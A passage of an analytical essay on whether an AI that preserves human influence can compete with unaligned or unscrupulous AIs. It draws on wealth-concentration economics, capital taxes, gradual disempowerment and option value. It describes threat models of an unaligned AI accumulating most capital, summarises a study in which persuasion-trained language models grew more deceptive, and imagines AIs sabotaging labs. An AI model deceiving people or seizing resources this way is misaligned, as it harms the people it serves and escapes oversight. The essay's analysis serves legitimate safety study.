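Christiano's claim therefore holds if enough people are as patient as the AI, or if they find a way to commit part of their wealth to the future. It fails if everybody spends a little of every return indefinitely. When it holds, most of the human share passes to a minority. An AI that gathers influence for "people" would by then be gathering it mainly for the most patient of them, whose verdict may differ from everyone else's.

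Wei Dai thought it was too glib to dismiss the advantage as one-time, even if it does stay one-time. If people would conclude on reflection that they should have put much more weight on the long term, a single loss could still destroy much of the universe's potential value to them. He also noted that people's preferences are inconsistent over time, so someone can sincerely plan every year to start saving the next year and never save.

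ARC's AI will let people spend if it follows what they want now, but if it follows what it predicts they will later wish they had done, it may have to refuse them money today, which few people would regard as serving them.

Caution in investing also slows growth. If an investor can repeat a bet that doubles the money staked 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, staking 20% of their wealth each time typically gives growth of about 2.0% a bet. A cautious investor who stakes 5% typically gets about 0.9%, and a rival who stakes 20% and starts with 1% of the cautious investor's wealth would catch up after about 400 bets. But someone who stakes 40% typically gets poorer, so a rival doesn't gain by taking ever larger risks.

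### The most patient owner

Economists have long studied a version of this race between households instead of AIs. Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) shows that in the standard growth model, wealth ends up with the most patient households. According to Hayashi, if the return on capital stays constant, as in the saving model above, households split into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing, or to what they need to subsist, and those whose wealth grows without limit.

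Falling returns don't stop the most patient saver from ending up with all the capital. Suppose Anna will save for any return above 3% a year and Ben needs at least 5%. As capital becomes more plentiful, the return falls to 4%. Anna keeps saving, Ben starts spending what he has, and eventually she owns everything. But Bouché and Pakhnin found in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient owners can sometimes keep some of the capital if new people who own nothing keep entering the economy.

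Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved Ramsey's conjecture for his original model, and found that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. The household in these proofs could be an AI, since its patience is the only trait the proofs use. They do assume that everybody respects property and nobody taxes the winner.

Even so, the most patient households haven't taken over the world. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why and argue that AI could change this. The French economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital is of little use without more workers to use it. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Capital's share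 of income in developed countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%.

Robots that can do all the work end the shortage of labour. Each additional robot then stays useful, wages stop correcting the imbalance between capital and labour, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel expect that nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the transition, saved the most and invested for long-run growth. They were writing about human heirs, but an unaligned AI that reinvests everything fits that description better than any family.

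Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that capital's share could rise without reaching 100%, stopping at 70%, for example. To reach 100%, either robots must be perfect substitutes for people at every task, or the return on capital must stay above what savers demand however much capital there is. Land or energy could run short. Rapid progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, so their owners have to earn more just to replace them.

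The reply weakens the case for a fast race. If returns fall to a few per cent a year, the time to equality in the saving model rises from 46 years to about 900, which leaves people plenty of time to notice. Patient savers still tend to win, since the Ramsey result holds when returns fall. People would still earn wages in this case, so they could live well without owning much, but they couldn't direct what the machines were building.

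### Taxing savers

Christiano suggested that the majority could cancel the AI's advantage by taxing savers. In the model where people reinvest 90% of their returns, the state could do this by taking a tenth of the AI's returns and giving the money to people. The AI's capital would then grow no faster than theirs, and its share would stop rising.

Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Economists often favor a flat tax on consumption because it doesn't discourage saving. But Trammell and Patel point out that capital still ends up fully concentrated in the long run under that tax, even if the state shares the revenue equally. An AI that reinvested everything would never pay it.

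They also consider a rule that forces the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. American foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets annually. At a 5% return, the wealth of an AI under the same rule would stop growing. At a 100% return, the AI would still reinvest 95% of its income, while people would reinvest 90%, and it would catch up in about 92 years.

A tax on capital is harder to collect than to design, because owners can move new investment abroad. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. It takes about ten years for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital at a 5% return, but only one year at 100%. Once robots can do the work, factories could go almost anywhere, including international waters and outer space. A country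 that attracted the most capital might also outgrow the others until they could no longer threaten it with sanctions.

So the remedy requires the same sort of worldwide agreement as a limit on dangerous AI, and it is least reliable when returns are high, which is when people need it most. It also requires tax officials to find the AI's capital, which the AI might hold through companies with human directors. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

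### What honesty costs

People care about how their AI makes money as well as how they spend it. Christiano thought an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. If the scruples are strong, he wrote, strategy-stealing probably fails "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". He mostly expected the disadvantage to be small, but he wasn't confident.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide some evidence. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, to win over audiences with sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and an audience of 20 characters played by another language model chose between them. In one method, the researchers trained the model on the winning versions. In another, they also trained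 it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

They then matched each trained model against its untrained version and asked a third model to look for false claims. The table gives their results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

| Contest | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
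| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

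The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between sales and deception look worse than its table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, or about one more deceptive pitch in every 300.

Most of the gains didn't come from lying. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points. Even if every deceptive pitch had won, those pitches could account for only 1.3 of these points, so at least 4.6 came from pitches that the checking model passed. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. To measure more directly how much honesty reduces performance, researchers could train one model to win and another to win without false claims, then have them compete. Based on these results, the honest model probably wouldn't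 lose by much.

Businesses that run for months might give deception more room. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, researches products, watches its bank balance, and tells a second agent when to restock and what prices to set. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full year and adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent. In its Arena, several agents compete, each with its own machine. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent up to four online shops that share a warehouse.

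Such benchmarks judge an agent mainly by the money it has accumulated, according to *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark. That score counts a profit made by misleading a supplier the same as one made by finding a cheaper supplier, so it can show which model trades better but not what scruples cost. *E-Commerce Bench* also points out that language models play the suppliers in the vending simulations, so the same agent can get different results in different runs, and one lucky negotiation could hide a small cost of honesty.

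All of these experiments are weak proxies for a race between powerful AIs. El and Zou's models were small, and each contest lasted for one message. A deceived customer couldn't return the product, warn her friends or sue, so the experiments leave out most of the penalties for lying in ordinary business and overstate what an unscrupulous agent gains. But they also understate that gain, because a shopkeeper's lie is a minor wrong compared with what a powerful AI might do to get an advantage, such as sabotaging a competitor's laboratory or poisoning a water supply.

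The experiments also leave out the majority's power to enforce its scruples. El and Zou based their check of the sales pitches on American consumer protection law, which already forbids deceptive selling. Where courts enforce such a law, liars are punished when caught, so an honest seller doesn't lose much to them. A powerful AI may be harder to catch than a shop, and it may operate in places where no court has authority.

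### Losing influence while every AI obeys

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future even without an unaligned AI in the race. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without them. Selling coffee to workers is profitable because they earn wages. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI does the work and the fighting, businesses and governments have less reason to serve people, even if elections continue.

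Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or grow richer while they control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues stress that neither outcome requires an AI to disobey, since each system can do exactly what its owner asked while their combined effect moves society away from what people want.

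Trammell and Patel expect AI to make it easier for people to bind their heirs, for example through trusts that the heirs can't quickly spend. Suppose a woman leaves her fortune to a trust and instructs its AI to reinvest every return for a thousand years. Because the AI obeys perfectly, no living person can decide what the growing fortune buys, although her descendants own it on paper. The saving model implies that trusts like hers would outgrow those with looser rules, until AIs were managing much of the world's capital on instructions from dead people.

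Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people closely involved in decisions to lose to firms that don't. A government could tax the winners and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer rely on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often have less need to answer to their people.

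Christiano's 2019 post gives a reason to doubt that institutions would drift so far by themselves. He thought companies and bureaucracies were bad at defending aims of their own. In his view, a company of 10,000 people has great influence mostly because it is an alliance of its employees and shareholders, and it uses most of that influence to pay them. When it behaves badly, it is usually because influential people want the money. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI removes the employees from the alliance. The shareholders remain, so the disagreement is partly about whether a small group of owners could still direct firms they no longer understand.

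Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics. They doubt that democracy depends on workers being necessary for production, because people may also get a say if they can do enough damage when ignored. Redistribution might even become easier, since the state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard. Keeping political power would take deliberate effort, they suggest, just as people had to go to the gym to stay fit once physical labour declined. But relying on the public's ability to threaten serious damage is alarming, and an AI-run police force might be able to remove that ability.

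*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose ground. This matters because a slow process gives people chances to respond. A financial crisis or a strike by workers who are still needed could slow or reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect such responses to be difficult, because firms that profit from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

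An AI of ARC's kind might offer some protection. It should count being rich on paper but powerless as a loss, so it would advise the woman in the example to let a living person change the trust's instructions. But that would mean accepting slower growth than a stricter trust would achieve, which is the same handicap again. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Both numbers could be high even if people could still step in, so researchers would also need to know how often people had tried to overrule an AI and succeeded.

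## What waiting costs and what it protects

The longer people take to decide what they want, the more influence they lose to rivals through spending and scruples. An AI that waits for their verdict therefore benefits them only if they gain something from the delay that is worth more than the lost influence. Economists call this gain option value and have worked out how to calculate it for decisions about land.

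### Why an irreversible choice can be worth postponing

Arrow and Fisher began their 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by criticizing studies of pollution for treating uncertain damage as certain. The economist Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or leave it standing. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable plants. It can't get the forest back after clearing it, but if it waits, it can still clear it later.

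The formal version in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, has two periods. Let *B₁* be the benefit in the first period, *B₂* the benefit in the second, and θ the fact that nobody knows yet. If the government will learn θ before it chooses again, leaving the forest for now is worth

*B₁*(leave) + E[max(*B₂*(leave, θ), *B₂*(clear, θ))],

where E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. If it instead settles the second period's choice today, using averages, leaving the forest for now is worth

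*B₁*(leave) + max(E[*B₂*(leave, θ)], E[*B₂*(clear, θ)]).

The first amount is never smaller than the second, because someone who learns the facts can pick the better option in each case, while someone who relies on averages must pick one option for all cases. The difference between the amounts is the option value, and it doesn't depend on the government disliking risk.

Postponing a choice has this value only if the choice is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain and people can learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing when no further information could resolve the uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) adds that an irreversible action may still be right, because its benefits can outweigh the value of keeping the option.

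People can also be uncertain about what they will want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) values assets such as biodiversity when future preferences are uncertain, and finds strong reasons to conserve them. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty has the same effect as giving future benefits more weight. This is the closest economic parallel to an AI that keeps choices open until people reach a verdict.

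The gain from waiting varies widely. The OECD chapter describes work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. It also describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the improvements.

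### Waiting while rivals gain

None of these cases has a rival who gains while the decision-maker waits. Suppose people could launch probes that would spread their present values to other galaxies and could never be recalled. There is a 0.7 probability that, on reflection, they would value this at +10, and a 0.3 probability that they would value it at −10. If they wait, they learn which value is right and launch only if it is +10.

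- Choosing now: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Waiting to learn: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The option value is 3. If rivals take a share *f* of the prize during the wait, waiting is worth 7(1 − *f*), which is more than the 4 from launching at once as long as *f* is below 3/7, or about 43%. If rivals take 1% of what remains each year, waiting is better than launching at once for about 56 years. That falls to about 11 years if they take 5% a year, and two and a half if they take 20%.

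These figures assume that reflection always gives the right answer, that launching at once loses nothing to rivals, and that whatever rivals gain is lost but does no further harm. The table shows how some other assumptions change the result.

| Assumption | Choosing now | Waiting, before any loss to rivals | Largest share people can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 7 | 43% |
| Reflection gives the right answer 90% of the time | 4 | 6 | 33% |
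| Reflection gives the right answer 80% of the time | 4 | 5 | 20% |
| The bad outcome is twice as bad (−20) | 1 | 7 | 86% |
| Rivals do as much harm with their share as people would have done good | 4 | 7 | 21% |

If reflection were right only 70% of the time, waiting would gain nothing, because launching now already has a 70% chance of being right. The fourth row is the most favourable to ARC. When a mistake could be catastrophic, people could lose most of the prize by waiting and still be better off than if they had launched now.

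The example also assumes that people can learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for waiting weakens when learning requires acting. An oil company, for example, may have to drill before it knows whether there is oil. If any amount of drilling reveals everything, the company should drill one small exploratory well. Similarly, if people could launch 1% of the probes and learn the verdict from the result, the plan would be worth 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 7 = 6.97, almost as much as waiting, and it might be much quicker. Some questions about the future may be like this, since people may not know whether they like a new kind of society until some of them have lived in it. But a trial using probes that can build copies of themselves might not stay small.

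Waiting can also do damage even if nobody is competing. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where acting commits money that can't be recovered, but delay may allow irreversible warming. People may also dislike the sacrifice that waiting requires. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. People who insist on a steady standard of living might refuse to give up much now for a better-informed choice later.

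### How fast the universe gets out of reach

The most obvious drawback of waiting is that the universe is expanding and carrying distant galaxies away, so a civilization that starts later can reach fewer of them. Christiano expected a delay of a few decades to make almost no difference.

We can check this with a rough calculation. According to *A Map of the Universe*, we can no longer reach galaxies with a redshift above 1.69, whose light arrives stretched to more than 2.69 times its original wavelength. That limit is now roughly 15 billion light years away. A signal sent today could eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ of the observable universe's roughly 6 × 10²² stars, or one in thirty. Each year of delay shortens the signal's reach by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 15 billion each year, or one part in five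 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord has given about the same figure.

A fifty-year wait would therefore lose about one part in 100 million, and a thousand-year wait one part in five million. Christiano expected people to move beyond temporary arrangements before using most of the universe's resources, perhaps within a thousand years, so even the long version of his plan loses very little to expansion. The losses add up over much longer periods. *The expanding universe* (2017) calculates that when the universe is 100 billion years old, about seven times its present age, galaxies now more than 92 million light years away will be out of reach.

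Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He argues that the accessible universe could support a very large number of happy people, so on plausible assumptions each year of delay in settling it loses an extremely large amount of potential well-being. But he concludes that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should focus on raising the chance that settlement eventually happens instead of hurrying it. Cutting the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

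Cosmic expansion alone would take almost three billion years to cause the 43% loss that people could accept in the example, while rivals taking 1% a year would cause it within a lifetime. For someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, nearly all the loss from waiting therefore comes from competition. People who care more about those alive today may see it differently, because fifty years without a cure for a disease would mean deaths that distant galaxies can't make up for. ARC's AI would not have to withhold the cure, since it postpones only the choices that settle the distant future.

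### When thinking uses up the time

Wei Dai objects that the most valuable decisions may have to come early. In *(Logical) Time is of the essence* he measures time by how much computation people have used, not by the clock. If he is right, an AI that spent a great deal of computation racing for resources would have delayed too long, even if only a year had passed.

The idea comes from work on agents that predict one another. *Logical Time* proposes that when two players have thought about a game for a while, the same game between them with less time to think counts as an earlier round. In *The Commitment Races problem*, an agent that chooses by consequences gives way to any commitments it learns others have made, so every agent is under pressure to commit before learning about the others.

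Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing ten points. Each names a demand, and if the demands add up to more than ten, both get nothing. Ben commits to eight without giving Anna any thought. Anna thinks for longer, works out what he has done, and asks for two, because anything more would leave her with nothing. Because of her extra thought, she gets three points fewer than she would in an equal split. If she had also committed early, to five, both would have got nothing.

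Wei Dai was writing about acausal bargaining, in which civilisations that never meet each work out what the other would agree to. One reply is that only some kinds of thinking use up logical time. An AI could spend any amount of computation on better ways to cool its hardware and hardly affect a bargain with a distant civilisation, but thinking carefully about how that civilisation bargains would matter a great deal. People could then put off these decisions for as long as they liked, provided they learned nothing relevant to them. If bargaining with rival AIs on Earth taught the competing AI too much, people could later replace it with one that had learned none of this.

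This reply does more to keep the AI competitive in the race for resources than to protect the reflection that is meant to follow. People who spend decades working out what they value will probably think about fairness, threats and what they owe to strangers, all of which matter in bargaining. They would have to either avoid those subjects or leave the bargaining to an AI that knew only what people know today. Leaving it to the AI would mean the less informed party decides, which waiting was supposed to prevent.

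Nobody has solved commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a solution in 2025, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the method might keep small conflicts between commitments from growing into disasters. Still, the objection depends entirely on bargains that nobody has observed and whose existence is disputed. It is a reason to look for decisions that more thinking would make worse, but a weak reason to make irreversible choices now.

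### What has to stay open

A more ordinary worry is that somebody will settle the important questions while everyone else is still deliberating. The first group to reach a star system might keep it permanently if defence turns out to be easier than attack. The first states to agree on who owns the Moon's resources, or how many votes an AI system gets, would create owners and voters with a reason to defend the arrangement.

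Values could become permanent too. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that events this century could have effects that last as long as civilisation does. In the past, laws and regimes changed partly because the people who enforced them died or changed their minds. An AI that enforced a constitution would not have to do either. Its owners could store identical copies in many places and check them against one another, so the hundredth generation of citizens could live under the same interpretation as the first. Longer human lives could have a similar effect if rulers never had to hand over power.

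For a later verdict to have any effect, three things have to survive until people reach it.

| What must stay open | How it could close | What an AI could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Living people who are free to think and disagree | An attack, mass persuasion or a government that punishes dissent | Defend people and make sure that they can hear opposing arguments |
| Institutions that people can change | A constitution with no means of amendment, enforced by machines | Advise against permanent rules and support ones that expire unless people renew them |
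| Resources that nobody has committed | A first wave of settlement, or trusts that bind the owners' descendants | Hold some wealth in flexible forms and oppose early claims to other planets |

Losing any one of them would make the others much less useful. If each independently has a 90% chance of lasting through the wait, there is about a 73% chance that all three last. In the example, waiting is then worth about 5.1 before any losses to rivals, and it remains the better choice only if those losses stay below about 22%, instead of 43%.

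The OECD chapter notes that irreversibility comes in degrees, because a forest can grow back on farmland even though it will not be the same forest. People might similarly recover from a bad constitution, though with great hardship and without everything they had before. An AI should therefore be more willing to let people experiment with a tax system than with a machine-enforced charter, because a tax system is much easier to reverse.

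Keeping humanity's options open also means stopping people from closing them, which can itself become a kind of lock-in. Suppose an alliance bans all settlement beyond the solar system until humanity has finished reflecting. Whoever enforces the ban and decides when reflection is finished has a strong reason to say that it isn't. An expiry date would limit their power, but only if someone else were strong enough to hold them to it. The safest version would probably ban only a short list of actions that can't be undone, though people would still have to give up some influence to enforce it.

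### Whether people would use what they kept

Fisher's formula assumes that the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the better option. A government that left the forest standing but never sent a botanist into it would gain nothing by waiting. People could likewise learn nothing while they wait, then use the influence their AI had kept for them to do whatever they would have done at the start.

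Suppose there is a probability *r* that whoever holds power after the wait has really reflected, and otherwise they launch the probes on today's best guess. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *f*)(7*r* + 4(1 − *r*)) = (1 − *f*)(4 + 3*r*).

When *r* is one half, waiting is worthwhile only if people lose no more than 27% of the prize. When *r* is one quarter, the limit is about 16%, and if nobody reflects, any loss makes waiting a mistake.

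It isn't obvious that *r* would be high. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people, left to themselves, would both arrive at the right moral views and be moved to act on them. People who are already rich and safe have little reason to question beliefs that suit them. Pressure from rivals, which Wei Dai thinks made societies reason carefully, would be gone. And if the most patient savers end up with most of the wealth, they will also have the most power, though patience is weak evidence of good reasoning.

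Reflection can also go badly. Christiano admits that a person's reflective self might turn out selfish and opposed to what she values now. He thinks this is no reason to look elsewhere, because reflection could include any better method for finding out what people really want. Christiano and colleagues similarly accommodate people who distrust human judgment by letting a delegate in their chain pass the decision to a machine. In both cases the outcome still depends on someone near the start choosing a good process.

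Misuse does more damage than failing to reflect. Suppose power has a probability *m* of ending up with someone who uses it for a result worth −10, such as a permanent tyranny. Ignoring any loss to rivals, waiting is then worth 7(1 − *m*) − 10*m*, or 7 − 17*m*, so choosing now is better once *m* is above 3/17, or about 18%. But choosing now carries the same risk, because whoever launched the probes today might also be a tyrant, and opponents would have had less time to resist.

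Spreading influence among many people doesn't by itself lower the average amount of misuse. If each of a hundred owners has a 20% chance of using their share badly, about twenty will. Spreading it helps if the other eighty can see the misuse and stop it, so the AI would have to preserve both people's wealth and their ability to restrain one another.

People could also release the influence in stages. An owner might get 1% of her share in the first decade and the rest only if the others were content with how she had used it. This would reveal carelessness fairly reliably, but it would be less useful against someone who behaved well for ten years to get the other 99%.
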